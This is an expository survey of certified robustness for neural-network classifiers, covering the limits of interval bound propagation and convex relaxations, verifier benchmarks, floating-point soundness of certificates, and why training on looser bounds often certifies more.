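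The theorem applies to the distance-based classifier that Yang and colleagues constructed. The classes in CIFAR-10 are separated by about 54/255, so a training image that moves by at most 8/255 stays within 8/255 of its own class and at least 46/255 from every other. A network that approximates these distances closely enough keeps the two ranges of distance apart, so IBP certifies every training image at that radius. However, the theorem puts no useful limit on the size of this network and doesn't show how to train it.

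### Three points on a line

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) studied a dataset of three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 belongs to the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust on all three at every radius below 1. But they proved that no ReLU network of any shape allows interval bound propagation (IBP) to certify all three points at all of these radii.

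Suppose there were such a network, with output f. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include this output. So some interval inside (−1, 1) would have IBP bounds that include 0, even though f is positive throughout it. IBP would therefore fail at any radius below 1 that is large enough to cover this interval.

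The simplest network for these points is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. Its true minimum on the interval from −r to r is 1 − r, so it is robust at the point 0 for radii below 1. Interval bound propagation treats both ReLUs as if they could equal r at once, although one of them is always zero, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r. It therefore certifies the point 0 only at radii below 0.5.

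A different network does much better. Let

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9)),

a step that stays at 0 until x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. Then take f(x) = 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x). Between −0.9 and 0.9, IBP finds that both steps are exactly 0, so f is exactly 1. Between 1.1 and 2.9, one step is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so f is −1, and the same holds on the other side. IBP thus certifies all three points at radius 0.9. For the middle point it still works up to 0.95, and then it fails in the same way as before. Steeper steps closer to −1 and 1 push this limit towards 1 but never reach it. For every radius below 1 there is a network that works, but no single network works for every radius below 1. This is why the two theorems are compatible.

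The step uses two hidden layers, and the limits are more severe with only one. Mirman and colleagues consider a longer row of points, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. At radius α, IBP cannot certify 2/α + 5 or more of these points (rounding 2/α up) for any network with one hidden layer. For example, it cannot certify nine points at radius 0.5 or 25 at radius 0.1. Yet a classifier with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of such points at every radius below 1.

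Mirman and colleagues offer these results as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy, above 95%. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain this gap, because it needs radii arbitrarily close to half the class separation, and the usual radii on CIFAR-10 are less than a third of that. The theorem also doesn't hold for activation functions that can fall as well as rise. For example, IBP is exact for 1 − |x| if the network uses the absolute value as its activation. In preliminary experiments, though, Mirman and colleagues found that networks with such activations were no easier to train or certify.

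### Exact bounds for different kinds of function

Tighter relaxations remove some of these limits. Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every input box. They ask which continuous piecewise linear functions, the only functions ReLU networks can compute, have at least one network for which a given relaxation is precise. DeepPoly, also known as CROWN, keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron. The triangle relaxation keeps two lower bounds, zero and the ReLU's input, and a multi-neuron relaxation describes several neurons jointly.

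| Relaxation | Number of inputs | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | one | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | one | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | one | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | one | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | several | no | no | no |

DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can both be precise for convex functions of one input, but the triangle relaxation is precise for exponentially more of the networks that compute a given function. With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on convex, monotone functions.

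The maximum of two numbers is an example of such a function. A network can compute it as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the maximum. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be as high as (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is then y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function is precise either. This is surprising because the exact range of an increasing function over a box is easy to compute by evaluating the function at the lowest and highest corners.

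These negative results concern exact bounds. By the 2020 theorem, a network can approximate max(x, y) as closely as desired and have bounds with arbitrarily small error. Such bounds are enough for a certificate with a positive margin. The practical questions are how large such a network must be and whether training can find it.

### Relaxing whole layers at once

A multi-neuron relaxation gives the exact upper bound for max(x, y) because it includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which means that ReLU(x − y) + y is at most 1. The strongest version that works one layer at a time computes each layer's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the layer's possible input-output pairs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even this version can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

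Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two ReLU neurons, u₁ and u₂. Each neuron can reach 2 only when the other is 0, and when both are positive, their sum is at most 1. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This expression is zero only at (1, 1), which the first layer can never output, and its true minimum is 1. But (1, 1) lies halfway between the possible points (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex region that contains those two also contains it. Constraints on later layers cannot remove the point, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues show that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true value.

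Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem unless the group includes the whole network. For groups containing any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network with an arbitrarily large error. They separate the two parts of the example with layers that pass their input on unchanged, adding enough of these layers that no group can connect the two parts.

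They also prove that two remedies work. One is to rewrite the network by appending a few neurons that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum on a given input set. This makes the layerwise bounds exact without changing the function on that set, but it is useless in practice because one has to know the exact bounds in advance. Mao and colleagues contrast this result with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on max(x, y), but that failure concerns exactness on every box, while the rewritten network has exact bounds on one chosen input set. On one such set, IBP would also be exact with a clip made of two nested ReLUs, like the step above. A fairer comparison would use max(x, y) itself, for which multi-neuron bounds are exact without any clipping.

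The other remedy is to divide the input set into convex pieces that remain convex after every layer. The layerwise bounds are then exact on each piece, and combining them gives the exact answer for the whole set. A single-neuron relaxation is guaranteed to be exact on a piece only when every neuron is stable there. If each method stops dividing once its bounds are guaranteed to be exact, the multi-neuron method never needs more pieces in the worst case, and in one example DeepPoly needs exponentially more. However, each piece takes more computation with the multi-neuron method, because the convex hull of a large layer is hard to compute.

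### Why a fixed network is hard to verify

Salman and co-authors showed in 2019 that, on a given network, many verification methods, including IBP and DeepPoly, can be no more precise than the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so a method that relaxes each neuron separately must include all of it. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. According to Baader and colleagues, Salman's group found that even with the triangle relaxation, many networks had a substantial gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy.

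Removing all of this slack is NP-hard, and a short construction shows why. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in all cases. A ReLU network can encode it as follows:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not c" becomes 1 − c.
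- The clause above becomes the term ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is zero exactly when the clause is true.
- Each input x also contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

The margin is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. If every input starts at 0.5 and can change by up to 0.5 (an l∞ perturbation of 0.5), the margin stays positive throughout the perturbation set exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network with one hidden layer could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. This result applies to the worst case, and many trained networks are far easier to verify.

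### What makes branch and bound time out

Branch and bound splits unstable neurons into their "on" and "off" cases. Each split removes that neuron's triangle relaxation and can tighten the bounds of other neurons. The method certifies the input only if it finds a positive lower bound on the margin in every case within the time limit.

The number of cases depends on how much slack the splits have to remove. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that makes this easy to calculate. It uses pairs of neurons that receive the same signal s but have different biases, such as ReLU(s + 0.1) and ReLU(s − 0.1). The first minus the second is never negative. The margin is a positive constant plus the average of this difference over all pairs, so the network is robust for every possible input.

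If s can be anywhere between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.405 for their difference. Splitting the first neuron and recomputing the bounds of the second raises the bound to 0 in both cases. Suppose there are 40 pairs with independent signals and the constant is 0.3. The average slack must fall below 0.3, which takes 11 splits along every branch and produces 2¹¹ = 2,048 cases. Lowering the constant to 0.1 changes only the margin and leaves the number of unstable neurons the same, but it increases the work to 31 splits along every branch and about 2.1 billion cases.

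### Robust networks that defeat current verifiers

Ordinary benchmarks cannot show how often verifiers miss a true guarantee, because nobody knows whether the network is robust when a verifier times out. So Troxell and colleagues built VeriStress-GT, which generates networks and inputs that are robust by construction. They ran five leading verifiers on 225 of these problems on a server without graphics processors, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved correctly. A dash means the verifier could not process that type of network.

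| Structure | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that shrink every perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Early layers constant on the perturbation set | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Worst case at a corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Pairs that are never both off | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
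| Radius just below the true limit | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

The networks in the remaining 35 problems use attention, the mechanism that lets language models combine information from different positions in a text. Every verifier that could process these networks solved all 35 problems.

The first two rows show that a large network can be easy to verify. In the first, each block of layers shrinks differences between inputs by at least a fixed factor, so bounds narrow with depth. In the second, the early layers map every allowed input to the same point, so the output is constant no matter how deep or wide the rest of the network is.

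Verifiers can fail to certify a robust network when its robustness depends on a relation between neurons that their relaxations discard. Paired biases are one example. Another is pairs of neurons whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one of the two is on. A relaxation that treats the two separately allows both to be off. PyRAT solved all 14 problems of this second kind in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou solved only two.

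In the corner problems, the correct class has a constant score, and every other class's score is a convex function of the input. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove robustness. Relaxing the neurons individually doesn't use this fact. Sampling found almost no variation in how the margin responds to the input, yet the verifiers slowed down or timed out as the gap between the IBP bound and the smallest sampled margin grew.

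A verifier can also fail because of the choice of radius. Troxell and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for some small networks and set the radius just below it. At 99.9% of this distance, several verifiers reported adversarial examples that do not exist, so not all the failures in that row are timeouts. They attribute these false reports mainly to numerical tolerances.

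For the polynomial networks, which raise neuron values to a power instead of applying ReLU, Troxell and colleagues varied one property at a time. With five problems per setting and a limit of 300 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved all five for 50 to 300 inputs, for 50 to 500 hidden neurons, and at every power up to 16, but only two at power 22. Moving the perturbation set closer to the decision boundary also reduced the number solved, from five to one. The robustness of these problems is less certain than that of the others, because Troxell and colleagues checked it with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss an adversarial example.

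Troxell and colleagues also looked for properties that predict timeouts, including on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The share of unstable neurons had little effect when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. In one benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, the final 16 problems had relative IBP gaps above 200,000, several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In another benchmark, seven problems solved by at most two verifiers had margins sensitive to more than 1,000 coordinates. These findings are correlations. The constructed networks establish that a verifier can fail on a robust network, but they are much more regular than trained ones and don't establish how often this happens in practice.

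### Certificates that are false on the deployed machine

A verifier can also make the opposite error and certify a prediction that an allowed perturbation can change. Bugs can cause this. While developing VeriStress-GT, Troxell and colleagues found a verifier that declared some non-robust networks robust, and its developers have since corrected it. But even a verifier that has no bugs and handles its own rounding errors correctly can issue a false certificate. Its proof usually assumes that the network computes with real numbers, while a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits.

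Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it may change from run to run. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding always produces an interval that contains the real-number result. But Szász and colleagues prove that the interval may not contain the deployed network's output if the network adds terms in a different order from the interval calculation.

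A network can be built with hidden neurons that detect how the machine computes a sum and then change the network's predictions. One such MNIST network has a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, has an accuracy of 0.11% when it processes one image at a time and 98.11% when it processes ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. All of them missed the hidden behaviour in the network that detects precision. Among the three networks that detect the order of summation, all of them found it in the easiest and missed it in the hardest. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight computing environments tested, but a sound verifier would still have to rule out the orders that would make it misbehave. Interval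 bounds can be sound if the deployed machine always uses the same known order and the bounds follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

These networks are sabotaged, so they don't show whether rounding matters for ordinary ones. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier that compares the margin with a Lipschitz bound and works in exact fractions throughout. For ordinary networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, Murray found false certificates only at l2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, a search among images with normal 8-bit pixel values found none. Rounding errors in these ordinary networks are tiny, and most images pass the check comfortably.

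An adversary who controls the weights can make the certifier issue false certificates. Murray added one million to the output of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and such constants do not affect the Lipschitz bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding largely erases the small differences that determine the class. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that the network classifies differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

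A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding error, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set. The margin must exceed the sum of the perturbation and rounding effects. His certifier rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted and takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor.

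The stricter check certifies fewer inputs, but Murray found that the loss in certified accuracy was small on every dataset he tested except CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gives a tighter rounding bound, which recovers most of the loss on CIFAR-10. Murray also compared his certifier with GPUPoly, an existing verifier that accounts for floating-point execution. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image networks because its allowance for rounding was too large. Murray's method currently covers only fully connected networks. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is not verified.

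## Why does training on looser bounds often certify more?

On a fixed network, tighter bounds usually certify more predictions. Certified training should then also benefit from them, because the training loss would be closer to the true worst-case loss. Yet training with IBP, the loosest common relaxation, often gives the highest certified accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared IBP with four tighter relaxations to find out why:

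- hBox keeps exact linear expressions for stable neurons and uses a plain interval for each unstable one.
- DeepZ, which gives the same bounds as COAP, encloses an unstable neuron between two parallel lines.
- CROWN has the same upper line as DeepZ, but its lower line is either 0 or the neuron's input z.
- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bounds.

The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST, at an l∞ radius of 0.3.

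| Relaxation | Relaxation tightness | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness by taking one network from ordinary training and trying to certify the test images with each relaxation at 100 radii from 0 to 0.07. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, in per cent, against the radius. The highest possible score is 7, so IBP certified about 10% of the images on average over these radii and CROWN about 48%. For the last column, they trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with that same relaxation.

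In the tightness experiments, CROWN was the tightest and IBP the loosest on all eight networks, each trained with ordinary or adversarial training. IBP training reverses this order. On the IBP-trained network in the table, neither CROWN nor DeepZ certifies more than 46.7% of the images. But the choice of certifier doesn't explain the paradox, because none of the five relaxations certifies more than 74.0% on the DeepZ-trained network.

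Jovanović and colleagues also trained networks on Fashion MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and narrowly second in the other. All these comparisons use large radii, and tighter relaxations often do better at small ones.

### What a perfect optimiser would find

One relaxation is strictly tighter than another if its bounds are tighter on every network, so it certifies every input the other does. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best certified accuracy attainable with the tighter relaxation is then at least as high as with the looser one. The tighter relaxation certifies at least as many inputs even with the weights that are best for the looser one, and its own best weights do at least as well as those.

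hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so this result applies to the first two rows of the table. On the IBP-trained network, hBox also certifies 86.8% of the images. Weights that give hBox 86.8% therefore exist, but training with hBox found weights that give it only 83.7%. With a fully connected network, the gap was much larger, at 74.0% against 57.0%.

The theorem doesn't cover CROWN or DeepZ, since neither is strictly tighter than IBP. It also assumes an optimiser that maximises certified accuracy directly, whereas training minimises a loss on the training images. Training with a tighter relaxation can reach a lower loss and still certify fewer test images. The theorem therefore suggests that optimisation is the most likely cause, but it doesn't rule out others.

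### How a bound can jump

Training methods adjust the weights by gradient descent, which moves them in a direction based on the slope of the loss at their current values. That slope is a poor guide if the loss jumps nearby.

Jovanović and colleagues show how this happens in a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable parameter w, and output y = ReLU(x + w) + 1. The ReLU's input z = x + w ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable and the true minimum of y is 1, because some allowed x turns the neuron off.

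CROWN uses 0 as the lower line if the range of z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z otherwise. For w ≤ 0 the line is 0, so the lower bound on y is 1, which is exact. For w > 0 the line is z, whose minimum is w − 1, so the bound on y is only w. The bound therefore drops from 1 at w = −0.01 to 0.01 at w = 0.01.

Suppose training needs to raise this bound. At w = 0.01 the slope is 1, so gradient descent increases w and raises the bound slowly, although a small decrease in w would immediately raise it to 1. At w = −0.01 the slope is 0, so the gradient doesn't show that the bound would drop sharply if another part of the loss pushed w upwards.

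hBox has a different kind of jump, at the point where a neuron becomes stable. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), their difference is always 0. While they are unstable, hBox treats them as independent intervals, and its lower bound on the difference approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 they become stable, their expressions cancel, and the bound is suddenly 0. IBP and DeepZ never jump. The slope of DeepZ's lines is u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits on z. It tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u does, so the lines merge into the exact output of a stable neuron.

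### How a bound can become strongly non-linear

A continuous loss can still have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues call a relaxation sensitive if its bounds can be complicated functions of the weights. To measure sensitivity, they shift the first layer's weights by δ in a fixed direction and follow the bounds through the network.

IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ, because later layers only add up multiples of the limits or replace a limit with zero. DeepZ and CROWN multiply the input of an unstable neuron by u/(u − l), which depends on δ. After the first ReLU layer, the bound is a ratio of polynomials of degree 2. The next linear layer adds up M of these ratios, one per neuron, and putting them over a common denominator can raise the degree to 2M. Each further pair of ReLU and linear layers can multiply the degree by 3M.

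For three linear layers with 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000 with DeepZ or CROWN and 20,100 with CROWN-IBP, which takes its slopes from the simpler IBP bounds. The degree stays at 1 with IBP and hBox. The figures of 60,000 and 20,100 are upper limits, and the actual bounds may be much better behaved.

### Evidence for the two causes

Jovanović and colleagues ran gradient descent on networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. In one network, the CROWN bound had a higher maximum than the IBP bound, but gradient descent crossed a discontinuity and ended at a lower value. In another, the DeepZ bound was tighter than the IBP bound everywhere along the search direction, but gradient descent stopped at a poor local maximum. They picked these networks from a number of random ones because they were the clearest illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

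Jovanović and colleagues also tracked jumps and sensitivity during training on MNIST. hBox had many jumps early on and fewer later, as neurons became stable. Networks trained with CROWN or hBox ended up with few jumps but still performed poorly. They think this suggests that the damage happened earlier in training. DeepZ was highly sensitive almost from the start.

Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both problems. This is consistent with IBP certifying the most, but any other property unique to IBP would be too. The two properties also don't predict how the other four rank, since CROWN-IBP has both problems but certifies more than DeepZ, which has only one. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP's lower degree may explain this.

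The size of the effect depends on the network and the training settings. For the fully connected MNIST network, IBP scored between 65.0% and 74.0% across ten random seeds, and the main comparison uses the highest figure. Doubling the learning rate reduced IBP to 61.1% but left CROWN-IBP at 70.3%. The result is much more consistent for the convolutional network, where IBP stayed at least 8 points ahead of CROWN, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP across changes in initialisation, regularisation, learning rate, optimiser and amount of training data.

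### Why repairing one property harms another

Using z as the lower line for every unstable neuron removes CROWN's jump but creates a new one where a neuron becomes switched off for every allowed input. Just before that point, the lower line still reaches down to l, which is negative, and just after it, the relaxation gives exactly 0. Using z as the lower line for switched-off neurons as well removes the new jump, but this gives a very loose bound on neurons whose output is known to be 0. Both versions did worse than CROWN in training. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such modifications, and none did better than IBP.

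They came closer to a controlled test of continuity by loosening IBP. Before each ReLU layer, they widened every interval by an amount that rises steadily to a maximum ω, drops to zero and rises again as the interval's limits change. Making the drops more frequent adds jumps but leaves the average widening about the same. With ω = 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% with the fewest jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. With ω = 0.01, the number of jumps made almost no difference. Large, frequent jumps evidently can harm training, but more frequent drops also make the bound steeper between them, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

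### Smoothness of the loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) give a related explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. Certified training usually starts with a small radius and gradually increases it. On CIFAR-10 with a final radius of 8/255, COAP and CROWN-IBP had lower losses than IBP at first but did worse by the end. Their losses also varied much more along each gradient step, and COAP's early gradients and CROWN-IBP's later ones often changed direction between steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that tight bounds help training fit the small initial radius, but that this variation in the loss then keeps training from finding weights suited to the full radius.

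Lee and colleagues' theory attributes the roughness to the linear expressions g·x + b that bound each neuron, whose coefficients g depend on the weights. They derive a limit on how much the loss gradient can change from one step to the next, and part of this limit comes from changes in g. With IBP, g is always zero, so that part disappears. However, a higher limit for the other methods doesn't prove that their gradients change more. Jovanović and colleagues also object that the theory assumes a continuity that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack.

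Lee and colleagues then designed a training method to have both tight bounds and a smooth loss. It modifies CROWN-IBP by choosing a lower line with a slope between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, using a single gradient step that tightens the final bound. Most slopes end up at or near 0, which makes the loss smoother. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the method certified 90.2% of the test images, compared with 89.6% for IBP and 83.7% for CROWN-IBP. Setting all the slopes to 0 also gave a smooth loss, but the bounds were looser and the results worse, so smoothness alone is not enough. The method's bounds are also tighter than CROWN-IBP's, so its better result can't be credited only to its smoother loss.

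### Smoothing the loss directly

A cleaner test is to keep the relaxation fixed and change only the optimisation. Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, considered new training procedures more promising than new relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, developed a training procedure that replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by Gaussian noise. This procedure adds noise to the weights, and only during training, whereas randomised smoothing adds it to the input. They prove that, under mild conditions, the averaged loss has no jumps and its local minima are less sharp.

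In the example with the CROWN jump, noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives the averaged bound a slope of about −2.8 at w = 0.05, where the original slope is +1, so gradient descent moves w back across the jump to where the bound is exact. The noise has to be large enough to remove the bad minima without flattening the loss so much that gradient descent has no direction to follow.

Balauca and colleagues estimated the slope of the averaged loss with PGPE, which compares the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and needs no gradients. They tested it on networks with only a few thousand parameters and certified them all with the same complete verifier. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent.

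| Dataset and l∞ radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, partly because IBP gets 3 to 4 points worse. PGPE is a weak optimiser because it explores only 128 directions at each step, and IBP's loss was already smooth. The PGPE runs also began from adversarially trained networks, while the others did not. CROWN with PGPE beats IBP with ordinary gradients only at the two small radii. It makes up about 7.6 of the 10.5 points by which CROWN trailed IBP on MNIST at 0.3, and none of the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

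PGPE took more than a week on eight graphics processors in some experiments. For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues used randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), which averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3% certified accuracy with CROWN and RGS, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP. But MTL-IBP reached 63.2% on a network with 17 million parameters, and training a network of that size with CROWN requires too much computation.

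### Is the explanation causal?

These experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison of five relaxations because they change how training searches for weights but keep the bounds the same. They show that difficult optimisation limits CROWN at small radii, but not whether jumps or sensitivity cause the difficulty. RGS averages slopes, and a jump contributes nothing to the slope on either side of it. In the example above, the average slope at w = 0.05 is about +0.7, which still points away from the better bound. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS cannot handle jumps in general, yet when both methods trained the same small network, RGS matched PGPE on MNIST at radius 0.1 and beat it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The benefit of RGS must therefore come at least partly from something other than removing jumps.

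IBP may have a further advantage at large radii, where the paradox is strongest. IBP training constrains the weights heavily, which makes a network easier to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that relaxing this constraint helps most at small radii and can reduce certified accuracy at large ones. Balauca and colleagues suspect that CROWN doesn't constrain networks enough at large radii, where many more neurons may be unstable. On a larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, they certified 25.3% of the images using CROWN with RGS, compared with 29.1% using IBP. When they started from the IBP-trained weights, CROWN with RGS reached 29.3%. This is consistent with both explanations, since IBP training could have helped either by constraining the weights or by getting past the bad minima.

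Practice has changed little. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls IBP the method of choice for computing bounds during training because of its favourable optimisation properties. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods. When Mao and colleagues studied the limits of multi-neuron relaxations in 2024, these relaxations were used for verification but not for training. PGPE could in principle train with them because it needs no gradients, but the computation required would limit it to very small networks.

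## What does interval training do to a network?

IBP gives very loose bounds on ordinary networks, but on networks trained with IBP it certifies nearly all the predictions that survive an attack. Training must therefore change the network so that the bounds become more accurate. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, by Mao and colleagues, measures this change with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box that contains all the network's possible outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and 0.01 means that its box is 100 times as wide as it needs to be. Propagation tightness compares networks under a single relaxation, unlike relaxation tightness, which compares relaxations on a single network.

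IBP training can bring propagation tightness close to 1, but only by restricting the weights so much that the network loses accuracy. Training methods that restrict the weights less certify many more images than IBP at small radii, but hardly any more at large radii.

### Contributions that cancel

Mao and colleagues start with deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs, because both boxes then have simple formulas. Two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ compute W₂W₁x. If every input can change by up to ε, the radii of the boxes are

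smallest box: |W₂W₁|ε, IBP box: |W₂||W₁|ε,

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive and ε stands for a vector with the same entry throughout. In the smallest box, the matrices are multiplied before the signs disappear, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP removes the signs one layer at a time, so nothing cancels. The same pattern holds for any number of layers.

Suppose both matrices have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden neurons are then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂. The product W₂W₁ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so each output can change by at most 2ε. The product |W₂||W₁| has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so the IBP bound on the change is 4ε, and propagation tightness is 0.5. The extra 2ε in the bound on the first output comes from x₂, whose effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel in the output but not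 in the bound.

### When interval bounds are exact

IBP is exact on every input box if such cancellation never happens, meaning that for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero contributions through the hidden neurons have the same sign. Mao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for two-layer linear networks. Weights that are all positive satisfy it, and so do some weights with mixed signs. If W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and W₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), all entries of W₂W₁ and |W₂||W₁| have size 2, so IBP is exact. However, both hidden neurons compute x₁ − x₂, and the second output is always the negative of the first.

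The condition severely limits the functions such a network can compute. If no weight is zero and IBP is exact, then for any hidden neuron, the entry of W₂W₁ in row i and column j has the same sign as the product of the neuron's weight from input j in W₁ and its weight to output i in W₂. The first weight depends only on j and the second only on i, so every sign in the matrix is a row sign times a column sign. In any block of two rows and two columns, each row sign and each column sign appears twice, so the product of the four signs is positive and any three of them determine the fourth.

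The signs in the first row and first column of a d-by-d matrix thus determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 2, that is three out of four, but for d = 100, it is 199 out of 10,000. In an image classifier of this kind, if two pixels both raise the score for "cat", no other class can have a score that one raises and the other lowers.

Zero weights make it easier for interval bound propagation (IBP) to be exact, because they remove paths that would otherwise have to agree in sign. If W₁ is the identity matrix, only one path connects each input to each output, so IBP is exact for any W₂. Additional layers have the opposite effect because they add paths that must agree.

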